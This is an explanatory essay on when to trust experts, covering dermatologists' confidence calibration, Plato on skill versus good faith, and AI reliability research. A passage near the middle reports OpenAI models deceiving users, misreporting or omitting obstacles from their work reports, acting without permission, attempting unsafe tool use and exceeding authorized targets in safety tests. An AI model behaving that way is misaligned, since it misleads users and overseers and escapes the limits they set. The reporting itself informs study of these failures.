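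A client who wants to know which verdicts to question needs to know whether experts are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. This matters more to the client than whether experts are overconfident on average. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*. They showed 50 photographs of skin conditions to just under 70 medical students, trainee dermatologists and specialists, who chose between three diagnoses and rated their confidence. The students' confidence exceeded their success rate by about 15 percentage points, and the specialists' by about 6.

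Helm and colleagues also measured how well each person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The specialists averaged 0.35, the trainees 0.23 and the students 0.07. If a specialist got one picture right and another wrong, and was more sure of one answer than the other, she was more sure of the right one about 67 times in 100. For a student it was about 53 times, which is close to chance. So specialists have a weak sense of when they are wrong. In 12 per cent of the judgements about melanomas, the participant missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing. The participants saw only photographs, without the patient's history or a magnified view, so dermatologists should do better in a clinic.

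The specialists were right about 80 per cent of the pictures they answered fastest and only 50 per cent of those they took longest over. This gives some support to Goldman's idea that quick answers are a good sign, but only when the client is comparing answers from the same specialist. It doesn't show that the faster of two rival specialists is the better one.

Other recent studies also suggest that confidence is a useful but insufficient guide to accuracy. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a 2025 European study of facial melanoma, found that doctors' high-confidence verdicts were right between 75.9 and 79.9 per cent of the time in all four experience groups. A patient could therefore give a confident verdict about the same weight whatever the doctor's experience, but it would still be wrong more than one time in five. In *Exploring confidence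 in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, participants' confidence averaged 6.33 out of 10 for a lesion that only 34.9 per cent of them diagnosed correctly, but was slightly lower, at 6.06, for another that 53.6 per cent got right.

Socrates' explanation for this was that if medicine teaches a doctor that she knows about health, then a doctor who lacks some piece of medical knowledge also lacks what she needs to notice the gap. *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, a study of dermatological diagnosis, reaches nearly the same conclusion, that doctors need the same knowledge to judge their own confidence as to make the diagnosis. This would explain why telling people the right answers afterwards helps so little with hard cases. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy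 calibration*, feedback brought interns' confidence closer to their accuracy on easy cases but not on difficult ones. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, feedback didn't help, and it made residents underconfident about diagnoses they had got right. But these experiments were short, and Kahneman and Klein were thinking of years of feedback.

The worst experts are not necessarily the most deluded about their own skill. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, discusses an experiment in which 40 first-year surgical residents removed gallbladders from pigs. The quarter with the lowest marks from outside raters overestimated themselves, and the quarter with the highest marks underestimated themselves. But the researchers used the same marks to sort the residents and to measure how far off their self-assessments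 were. If the marks were partly due to luck, the unlucky residents would end up in the bottom group and seem overconfident, even if everyone judged themselves equally well.

A client who asks an expert "Are you sure?" will learn a little from the answer. He will probably learn more by asking whether his case is harder than the ones she usually sees, and how often she is right about cases like it.

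### Replace your own reasons, or weigh the expert's?

Suppose the patient has done what he can, and has good grounds to think the cardiologist is right about 95 per cent of murmurs like his. But he feels breathless on the stairs, and he suspects the valve is worse than she says. Philosophers disagree about what he should do with this suspicion.

Linda Zagzebski, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), holds that an authority's belief should replace a client's own reasons about the question rather than being added to them. The client is entitled to treat an expert as an authority if he conscientiously judges that he is more likely to reach the truth by believing what she does than by working it out himself. Jennifer Lackey holds that an expert is more like an adviser. The expert's verdict is evidence, often very strong, that the client should weigh with everything else he knows.

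The case for replacement is that people weigh badly. Suppose the patient would be right about 60 per cent of such questions by himself, the cardiologist is right about 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. If each question has only two possible answers, then out of 100 questions

- both are right about 57,
- only she is right about 38,
- only he is right about 3,
- both are wrong about 2.

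He will be right 95 times if he always follows her, but only about 77 or 78 times if he follows his own opinion in a random half of the 41 cases where they disagree.

But this is an argument only against weighing badly. A client who weighed correctly would notice that the expert is right in 38 of the 41 cases where they disagree, so he would follow her every time and also be right 95 times. He would also know that her verdict is a little safer when he agrees with it (57 out of 59, or 97 per cent) than when he doesn't (93 per cent), which might be a reason to ask for another scan. A client who had replaced his own reasons with her verdict would have lost that information. Lackey's view is better for a client who can weigh evidence properly, but many people tend to overrate their own hunches, and Zagzebski's is safer for them.

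Suppose the cardiologist is wrong about the valve, which is well within her field. Neither view protects the patient from her mistake. This may be one of the three cases where only he is right, but he can't tell it from the thirty-eight where only she is, so following her was still the best thing he could do. It would be different if he had noticed another patient's name on the scan. Even Zagzebski could let him keep that as a reason to doubt that the cardiologist has used her skill on *his* heart, since it isn't a reason about valves.

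Suppose instead that she is right about the valve, but as he gets dressed she glances at a lump on his neck and tells him it is nothing. He knows that the lump has doubled in size in a month, but she hasn't asked. On Zagzebski's view he should not replace his own reasons with her judgement here, because his grounds for trusting her were about hearts. This is the right answer, but he will reach it only if he notices that the lump is outside her field, and she sounds just as sure about it as she did about the valve. If he doesn't notice, he will treat her as an authority on the lump too and disregard its growth.

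On Lackey's view, the lump's growth still counts, so the patient has at least a chance of noticing that something is wrong. Her strongest objection to replacement is that a person who has set aside all his own reasons has no way to catch an authority's mistake. This matters even more if the expert is misleading him on purpose. But weighing doesn't solve the problem by itself. If the patient gives the expert's opinion of the lump the weight that her opinion of the valve deserves, it will outweigh anything he has noticed in the mirror.

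A defender of Zagzebski can reply that the doctor's judgement replaces only the patient's reasons about the medical question, and that he keeps his reasons for and against trusting her. But the same fact can be both kinds of reason. The lump's growth is a reason to think it is dangerous, and also to think that a doctor who didn't ask about it hasn't examined the lump properly. The patient can't ignore this fact when judging the lump and still use it when judging the doctor, because using it requires him to keep thinking about what it means. So he does better to follow her advice about the valve, and to tell her that the lump is growing and ask which doctor usually sees lumps like it.

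## Does skill guarantee that the expert serves the client?

A patient who asks a cardiologist about his heart valve relies on her both to read the scan correctly and to tell him what she sees. If she earned a fee for every operation, she might see that the valve needs no treatment and still recommend surgery. Socrates argues that no real doctor would do this, because medicine by its nature serves the patient. If he is right, a client doesn't have to worry about a skilled expert's motives.

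### A skill that lacks nothing

Socrates starts this argument as soon as Thrasymachus says he means the ruler in the most precise sense. In Shorey's translation of Plato, Socrates asks whether the doctor in that sense is "a moneymaker, an earner of fees, or a healer of the sick". Thrasymachus says the doctor is a healer. They also agree that a ship's pilot is a ruler of sailors and not a sailor, though he sails in the ship, because he is called a pilot for his skill.

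Socrates then asks what a skill needs. The human body is defective, so people invented medicine to look after it. If medicine were defective too, it would need a second skill, the second might need a third, and so on without end. But Socrates says that no skill has any defect or error, so a skill needs nothing for itself and serves only its object, as medicine serves bodies and horsemanship serves horses. Doctors also rule over the bodies they serve, and pilots over their sailors, so by the same reasoning the ruler of a city, in the precise sense, seeks the good of his subjects. This is the opposite of what Thrasymachus set out to prove.

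Nawar reconstructs the core of the argument like this:

1. Each skill provides something advantageous either to itself or to its object.
2. Each skill is perfect.
3. A perfect skill does not provide anything advantageous to itself.
4. So no skill provides anything advantageous to itself.
5. So each skill provides something advantageous to its object.

Socrates argues that every skill benefits those it serves. On Nawar's reading, he relies on the perfection of skill, which Thrasymachus has just insisted on. The text supports this reading, since Socrates states the general claim first and only then applies it to medicine and horses. Many readers have thought that he simply generalizes from medicine and sailing, which benefit patients and sailors. That argument would be weak, and it would assume what Thrasymachus denies.

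The argument is valid, and Thrasymachus can't easily reject the second premise, but other people can. A teaching hospital may let a trainee perform an operation that the senior surgeon would perform slightly better. The patient gains nothing from this, but surgery does, because there will be one more competent surgeon. Anyone who thinks that medical knowledge is still incomplete, or that new doctors have to be trained, will accept that medicine is sometimes practised for its own good.

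The third premise is true of skills but easily misapplied to people, since doctors, unlike medicine, have a use for money. Socrates moves from saying that medicine does not seek its own advantage to saying that no doctor, in so far as he is a doctor, seeks the doctor's advantage. Nawar notes this shift and suggests that it directs attention to what the skill aims at, whatever a particular person's motives for practising it. That makes the step defensible, but it also means that Socrates has said nothing about what a particular doctor will do when her own good conflicts with the patient's.

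### The shepherd and the sheep

Thrasymachus replies by asking whether Socrates has a nurse, since she fails to wipe his nose and hasn't even taught him to tell the shepherd from the sheep. He argues that shepherds fatten their flocks for the good of their masters and themselves, not for the good of the sheep as Socrates seems to think, and that rulers think of their subjects in the same way.

Behind the insults, Nawar finds three objections:

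- **The shepherd works for pay.** His skill may be perfect and need nothing, but he can still use it to get something for himself.
- **He gains at the sheep's expense.** Thrasymachus assumes that one party can profit only if another loses, and he admires the tyrant, who takes everything from everyone.
- **The benefit may go to a third party.** Ancient shepherds often tended flocks that belonged to someone else. Nawar suggests that doctors might similarly work for the benefit of a hospital board, an insurance company or the government.

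The shepherd is a good example because his work looks like care for most of the year. He finds the sheep grass and water, treats their sores and keeps wolves away. A stranger who watched him until the day before the slaughter could not tell whether he was serving the sheep or their owner, and the shepherd would need the same skill in either case.

A team doctor can be in much the same position. Keeping the players fit all season is good for both them and the club. Then the striker hurts his ankle before the final. The doctor knows that an injection will let him play and that playing may damage the joint for good. If she gives it without warning him, she is serving the club rather than her patient, even if her technique is perfect.

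### The skill of earning wages

Socrates answers the point about pay by treating wage-earning as a separate skill. He argues that each skill produces its own benefit. Medicine produces health, navigation produces safety at sea, and wage-earning produces wages. Some people become healthier by going to sea, but nobody therefore calls navigation a kind of medicine. Similarly, a doctor may receive a fee for healing someone, but the fee is not a product of medicine. Doctors, builders and pilots all earn wages, so they must all be practising wage-earning alongside their own skill. Socrates adds that rulers expect something in return for governing because governing itself does not benefit them.

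Most commentators dislike this argument. Nawar quotes one who calls it "perhaps the weakest in the early dialogues". One complaint is that wage-earning is a counterexample to the claim that skills serve their objects, because it benefits the person who practises it. Nawar replies that a single exception would only narrow the claim. He also thinks that Thrasymachus has to explain this odd skill, because Thrasymachus said that a skill is shown only in its proper product and so can't credit the shepherd's wages to shepherding.

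Nawar's defence works against the claim that a fee shows what medicine is for. A doctor who charges for her time may still be trying to cure her patients, and an unpaid doctor is no less a doctor. But Socrates has given every working doctor two skills, which can require different things. Suppose the cardiologist earns £5,000 if she operates on the valve and nothing if she leaves it alone. As a healer she should leave it alone, but as a wage-earner she should operate. If she operates, she has practised wage-earning without error. Socrates can say that she wasn't acting as a doctor, but he hasn't given the patient any reason to expect her to act as one.

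Thrasymachus' assumption that one person's gain is another's loss is the easiest of his points to answer. A patient who pays to have a dislocated shoulder put back is better off, and so is the doctor. Nawar thinks Socrates' later arguments in Book I allow for this, since they suggest that someone who benefits others may also benefit himself. It doesn't follow that both sides always benefit, and the sheep in Thrasymachus' example don't.

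Socrates later argues that an expert does not try to outdo other experts. A musician tightening the strings of a lyre wants them exactly as tight as another musician would, and a doctor prescribes the food and drink that another doctor would. Someone who tries to outdo everybody is therefore ignorant and not clever. Baima, in *Socrates, Thrasymachus, and Competition among the Unjust*, takes the ignorant people here to be those who sincerely but wrongly believe they are experts, and those who care only about looking clever. He notes that some doctors prescribe unnecessary drugs or perform unnecessary surgery for profit, but thinks Socrates does not have them in mind. These doctors are the hard case for Socrates, though, because a doctor who sells a needless operation may know what an honest colleague would prescribe.

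Socrates never answers the objection about the owner of the flock, as Nawar acknowledges. The objection refutes the first premise, because a skill that does nothing for itself may benefit somebody other than its object. The argument still supports a modest claim about what medicine is, namely that a person counts as a doctor because she can heal and not because she can send bills.

### Two virtues by definition

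The precise sense of "doctor" now includes correctness and good faith, both of which patients want. Thrasymachus said that no doctor errs, and Socrates added that no doctor seeks her own profit. Patients can completely trust a doctor in this sense, but a real doctor may have only one of these virtues, or neither.

Suppose a patient has had a needless operation because the surgeon either misread the scan or read it correctly and lied. A follower of Socrates can say that she was not acting as a doctor in either case, but the hospital needs to know which happened. If she misread the scan, the hospital should teach her to read scans. If she lied, training will not help, and the hospital should report her and review every operation she has recommended.

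Someone may object that good faith is part of being a good doctor, and that professions rightly expel members who betray their clients. That is a sensible way to use the title, but a profession that uses it this way has to check both skill and honesty before awarding it, and an anatomy exam doesn't test honesty.

### Missing on purpose

Plato also wrote the best argument on the other side. In the *Hippias Minor*, Hippias is proud of his arithmetic, and Socrates asks him who would be best at giving false answers about three times seven hundred. An ignorant man who wanted to lie might say 2,100 by accident, but Hippias could give a wrong answer every time because he knows the right one. Socrates adds that a runner who runs slowly on purpose is better than one who can't run any faster, and that an archer who misses on purpose is better at archery than one who misses while trying to hit. In the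 same way, he says, someone who harms bodies on purpose is better at medicine than someone who harms them by mistake.

Socrates had made a similar point in the *Republic*, shortly before Thrasymachus joined the conversation, when he got Polemarchus to agree that whoever is best at guarding against a disease is also best at producing it unnoticed. He was teasing Polemarchus about justice, but the claim about medicine is plausible. A doctor who knows how much of a drug will cure a patient also knows how much would be fatal, and which poisons cause deaths that look like heart attacks.

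Even if experts never err, they may not act in good faith. Suppose that a gambler pays Diana, an archer, to lose a competition. She aims at the straw a hand's breadth to the left of the target and hits it. She needed her knowledge to miss so narrowly that nobody suspects anything. According to Nawar, Thrasymachus' claim assumes that a person with a skill would succeed *if she tried*. Diana didn't try to hit the target, so her miss is compatible with even the most demanding version of the strict view, which concerns what happens when an expert tries to do her job, not whether she will try.

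At the end of the *Hippias Minor*, Socrates concludes that if justice is a skill or an ability, the person who does wrong on purpose, if there is such a person, must be the good one. Hippias can't accept this, and Socrates says he can't either.

Aristotle offers a solution in a brief remark in *Nicomachean Ethics* VI.5. He says that in an art, someone who errs on purpose is preferable to someone who errs unintentionally, but that in practical wisdom, as in the virtues, he is worse. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about how to live and act. A teacher who misspells a word on purpose, to see whether the class is paying attention, can still spell. A man who cheats his friends on purpose can't defend himself by saying that he knows how to be honest. Aristotle can therefore accept what Socrates says about archers and reject the conclusion about justice, because justice is not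 an art.

"Preferable" here means better *as a practitioner of the art*. A patient would still rather have a doctor who occasionally prescribes the wrong drug by mistake than one who poisons people expertly. But if Aristotle is right, an expert's character, not her skill, makes her use that skill for the client.

Skill and good faith may still be connected in practice. A doctor who cares about her patients is more likely than one who cares only about fees to find out what became of them, and so to learn from her mistakes. This gives a client some reason to expect that the best doctors care more than the worst ones, but it doesn't guarantee it, since ambition or curiosity can make a person study just as hard.

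### Fewer mistakes, as many lies

Greater skill makes accidental errors rarer, but by itself it does nothing to prevent intended ones. Suppose that 1,000 people with painful knees see a surgeon, and that 300 of them need an operation. An honest surgeon who misjudges one knee in ten will recommend an operation to 70 of the 700 who do not need one.

A second surgeon is much better at her job and misjudges only one knee in fifty. But she is paid for each operation, and she knowingly recommends surgery to a tenth of the patients whose knees she correctly recognizes as not needing it. Of the 700, she misjudges 14 and recognizes 686, so the number of needless recommendations is

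14 + (686 × 0.1) ≈ 83.

If she trained until she never misjudged a knee, the number of needless operations would fall to 700 × 0.1 = 70, the same as for the honest surgeon who is wrong about one knee in ten. Her training would remove all 14 accidental recommendations but add about one deliberate one, because she would recognize 14 more healthy knees and lie about a tenth of them. Patients who need surgery are much better off with her, since the honest surgeon misses 30 of them. But more skill cannot bring the number of needless operations below 70 if she keeps lying at the same rate.

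Her skill may also make the lies harder to detect. She can choose patients whose scans are ambiguous, so that a colleague who reviews the files will see a reasonable judgement. An examination would not expose her either, because it measures what candidates can do when they are trying to give the right answers.

Real figures rarely separate intended errors from accidental ones so clearly. In the research on cancer drugs that Goldman cites, studies with drug-company sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions far less often than those with non-profit sponsors. A difference in skill probably doesn't explain so large a gap, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied. A company may pay only for studies of drugs it expects to do well, or leave disappointing results unpublished. A researcher who wants a certain result can also unknowingly make a series of small choices that favour it. The client needs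 protection in all these cases, and a more skilled researcher wouldn't necessarily provide it.

Clients can do more about incentives than about character. The patient with the painful knee can get a second opinion from a surgeon on a fixed salary who will not perform the operation. If that surgeon judges the knee independently, she may catch either a mistake or a lie. A hospital can also pay its surgeons the same whether or not they operate, which will not make a dishonest surgeon honest but removes one of her reasons for lying.

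### Able to do it and allowed to do it

An expert can also fail a client without lying or seeking profit. Suppose a patient agrees to have his gallbladder removed. During the operation, the surgeon notices that his appendix is healthy but awkwardly placed, and she removes it too, to save him trouble later. She does it flawlessly, but he had agreed only to the gallbladder operation, so she was competent to remove the appendix but not authorized to. A first-year trainee who has a patient's signed consent for an operation she can't yet perform is authorized but not competent.

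An examiner can test a person's competence, but her authorization depends on what the client or an employer has permitted, so it can change overnight without any change in her abilities. For example, a locksmith who can open every door in the street is allowed to open only those whose owners have asked her to, and studying her skill with locks would not show which doors those are.

OpenAI faced a problem of this kind in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of an AI model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model showed more deception than its predecessor in internal tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. Yet Mint's *OpenAI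 scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted scope and making it persist when a task gets difficult. False reports don't show that a model intends to deceive anyone, as Diana does, but they still mislead the user.

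Greater ability doesn't always make this problem worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model will go beyond what it is allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. The older and less capable GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the company's own figures for one kind of situation. This kind of overstepping fell as ability rose from Sol to Astra, but GPT-6.1 was more capable than Astra and kept to its limits less well. A user therefore can't infer from a model's ability how well it will follow its instructions.

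In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company presented it as its most capable model for complex professional work. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as people intend, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A manager who relies on the model's report may therefore think that a job went smoothly when it didn't, however well the model did the rest of the work.

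## How far to rely on an AI system within its field

Suppose an accountant wants an AI system to check suppliers' invoices against their contracts. The system follows its instructions and reports honestly on its work, and the company that sells it has tested it on thousands of invoices like hers. It is therefore working within a field of competence defined beforehand. The accountant wants to know what she can justifiably believe about the next invoice it approves.

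In the ordinary sense, "working within its competence" gives her reason to expect the system to do about as well on her invoices as it did on those in the tests. If it got about 97 in 100 of the test invoices right, she can be about 97 per cent confident that this one is correct, as long as she knows of nothing unusual about it. She can't conclude that it is certainly correct. That would follow only if the phrase meant working without error, in Thrasymachus' precise sense, and then she would have to check the invoice before she could say that the system was working within its competence.

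But 97 per cent is an average. Before she leaves the system to work by itself, she needs to know how its success rate varies with the length of the job, whether it gives the same answer when asked the same question twice, and whether it can flag doubtful answers.

### Success half the time

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measures ability better than it measures reliability. Few people would give a job to an assistant who fails half the time, but an assistant who sometimes succeeds at a day's work can clearly do things that one who never succeeds can't.

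METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR measures a task's length by averaging the times of the people who succeed at it. The people who attempt it generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They know less about the background than a professional doing similar work in her own job, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance is 50 per cent. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

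The tasks a model completes reliably can be much shorter than those it completes half the time. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks (its 50% horizon) and 80% of 30-minute tasks (its 80% horizon). On METR's type of curve, the odds of success rise by the same factor each time the task length halves. Four hours halved three times is 30 minutes, and over those three halvings the odds rise from even to 4 to 1. If the curve kept its shape, this model's 90% horizon would be about 9 minutes, and its 99% horizon about 15 seconds.

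The 15-second figure is unreliable because a few badly designed tasks that no model could pass would be enough to distort the curve at that end. The gap between the 50% and 80% figures is also uncertain. In a review of its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models and often raise the 80% ones, so the published gap may be somewhat too wide. The choice of tasks matters even more. When METR (2026) released a new version of its tests with more tasks, its estimates for many models changed, so a 50% horizon from one version can't be reliably compared with an 80% horizon from another.

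If the accountant reads that a model can do four-hour jobs, she should ask how often it succeeds at them. If she wants it to succeed four times in five, she should expect it to handle only much shorter jobs.

### The same task five times

Two different systems can each have a success rate of 80 per cent. One does 80 of the accountant's 100 usual tasks correctly every time and fails the remaining 20 every time. The other has an 80 per cent chance of success on each task whenever she runs it.

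With the first system, she can find out which 20 tasks it fails and do those herself. She can't do that with the second, but she can run a task again. If its attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 99.97 per cent of the time (1 − 0.2⁵), and all five will succeed only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). The 99.97 per cent is useful if she can recognize a correct result. If she can't, and the task is to answer yes or no, she can take the majority answer, which will be right about 94 per cent of the time.

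Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, meaning systems that act through tools such as web browsers and databases. Each agent attempted every task five times. There were 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts online and working with files, and 26 customer-service tasks, such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. The researchers scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores 0.36.

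All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Overall reliability, which also took account of confidence and how well agents performed under changed conditions, rose only slightly over two years, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely on the others. The agents usually handled tool failures and changes in the order of a database's columns, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

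This is worrying for anyone who expects a model that can do a task once to do it again. But the consistency score can make progress look like decline. If an old model always failed a hard task and a new one succeeds four times in five, the score for that task falls from 1 to 0.36, though any user would prefer the new model. The study also used only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each, and companies have since replaced GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were among the newest models it tested.

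### A hundred steps

Small error rates add up over a long job such as the Tower of Hanoi. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with independent errors, has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake (0.99¹⁰⁰). To complete nine in ten such jobs without a mistake, it needs to get about 99.9 per cent of its steps right.

The calculation doesn't apply to 100 separate invoices, where one error spoils only one invoice and the accountant can expect 99 good ones. It also depends on the errors being independent. If the same 1 per cent of errors all fell in one job out of every hundred, the other 99 jobs would have no errors. So the accountant can't use the accuracy of single steps to work out how often long jobs will succeed, and has to test some long jobs.

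If somebody checks every step of a 100-step task and catches nine errors in ten before they do any damage, the error rate per step falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finishing rises from 37 to 90 per cent. This is partly why Rabanser and colleagues think that a system needs more reliability when it works unsupervised. A coding assistant that is right 90 per cent of the time can be useful to a programmer who reads what it writes, but it would be unacceptable if its mistakes went straight into a bank's software.

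### Why a model invents a birthday

Language models sometimes state falsehoods fluently on subjects they otherwise handle well, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3, a leading model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

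Their explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some of what it learns, such as spelling, follows patterns, so it can get new cases right. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has read thousands of biographies still can't work out the birthday of someone whose biography it has never seen.

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often a model makes false statements. They compare the model with a judge who has to say whether statements are true, when half of them are true and half are random plausible falsehoods. If the judge decides based on how probable the model makes each statement, then under certain conditions the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the judge's error rate. The factor of two makes sense in the extreme case of someone who knows nothing about people's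 birthdays. They would misjudge about half the statements, but if they had to make up birthdays themselves, they would be wrong nearly every time.

For facts without a pattern, they also predict how often the model will be wrong. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model at this stage should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. In the same way, if a fifth of the sightings in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species she has seen only once, there is about a one in five chance that the next bird will be of a species she has never seen. A model that imitates biographies will keep encountering people whose birthdays were not in its training text, and will write a date anyway.

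The second stage of training is supposed to correct such habits. Kalai and colleagues blame their survival on the tests that companies compete on, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing a birthday, with about one chance in 365 of being right, than by answering "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost nine points, a model should answer only when more than 90 per cent sure, because at exactly 90 per cent the expected gain (0.9 × 1) equals the expected loss (0.1 × 9). Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalizing uncertainty, and they doubt that adding a few special tests for hallucination would be enough.

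*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth apart from the texts a model learns from. If a model learns from Wikipedia, that version counts any statement not in Wikipedia as a hallucination, even if it is true. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the 2025 version, because it divides statements into valid ones and errors and also allows a model to answer that it doesn't know.

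AI systems also make mistakes on questions that don't involve rare facts. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the question and contains one D. They attribute such mistakes to a model's poor grasp of a pattern that does exist. A user who double-checked only obscure facts would not have caught the miscount.

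The theory explains why the name of a field is a poor guide to what a model has learned. "Biography" covers both Napoleon's birthday, which appears in thousands of texts, and a living professor's, which may appear in one. The two questions look similar to the user, and the model answers both with equal fluency.

### When the system declines to answer

Changing the tests would encourage a model to decline when it is unsure, but this helps only if it is unsure mainly about the questions it would get wrong. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If it can then decline, and does so on 150 questions, including 80 of the 100 it got wrong, it gets 830 of the remaining 850 right, or 97.6 per cent, but withholds 70 correct answers.

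If the system had declined 150 questions at random, it would have avoided about 15 errors and still been right on 90 per cent of the rest. The improvement comes entirely from its ability to tell its likely errors from its likely successes. But on a test that gives no credit for declining, its score would fall from 900 to 830.

Whether the user gains from a system that declines some questions depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a declined question 0, and an error −*c*. Answering everything is then worth 900 − 100*c*, and declining 150 questions is worth 830 − 20*c*. Declining is better when 80*c* is greater than 70, which means an error does more than seven-eighths as much harm as a correct answer does good. Someone checking a drug dose should want the cautious system, while someone looking for party ideas may prefer the one that answers everything.

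Rabanser and colleagues tested how well current models can detect their own errors by asking agents to rate their confidence after each task. Much as Helm and colleagues did with dermatologists, they measured both calibration (whether the ratings match the success rate) and discrimination (whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails). An agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time and always rates its confidence at 80 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone decide which tasks to check.

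Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the general tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older models. A user can therefore put more trust than before in a recent model's estimate of how often it is right, but not necessarily in its ability to tell which answers are wrong.

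Some of the models' apparent overconfidence came from errors in the tests. Other researchers found errors, such as a wrong answer key, in 24 of the customer-service test's original 50 tasks. An agent looked overconfident when it was sure of a correct solution that was marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks, the agents' calibration improved.

### 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a way to check some answers without relying on the confidence or record of whoever produced them. This became important for a very large number of claims in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad range of results from an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the results covered 372 problems in algebra, geometry, computer science and other subjects.

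International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that the company claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. If all the full solutions are right, the model fully solved about 6 per cent of the problems it attempted. Because these were open problems, that would show astonishing ability, but a system that fails at most of what it tries is not reliable in any ordinary sense.

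A mathematician who opens one of the manuscripts wants to know how many of the *published* claims are true, and nobody knows yet. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and the other two relied on the same construction. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company also revised 14 others to correct problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. These 17 are 2.4 per cent of the 722 manuscripts, but they are only the faulty ones that people found within days, so they are weak evidence of the total. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics, and human authors would probably need to make some too.

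Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. This would help users, because if the failures turned out to be concentrated in one branch of mathematics, they would have a reason to check the model's claimed successes there more carefully.

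Checking by reading is slow, especially because some of the papers are hard to understand. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When she asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, its answer described at least one of the best-known results as "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unable to follow the proof. For the same reason, one model's output can't settle whether another's result is correct.

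### What a checked proof guarantees

For many of the results, OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that, by the company's own count, 300 of the main results, or about 42 per cent, have such a proof. Sutherland is mainly worried about the rest.

If Lean accepts a complete proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms that the proof uses. A reader has to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean skip a gap. The proof is then equally reliable whether it came from a great mathematician or from a system that fails 94 times in 100. "Whatever Lean accepts is proved" is nearly as free of exceptions as "no craftsman errs", and much more useful, because anyone can run the check without already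 knowing whether the theorem is true. The remaining risk of a bug in Lean itself is very small.

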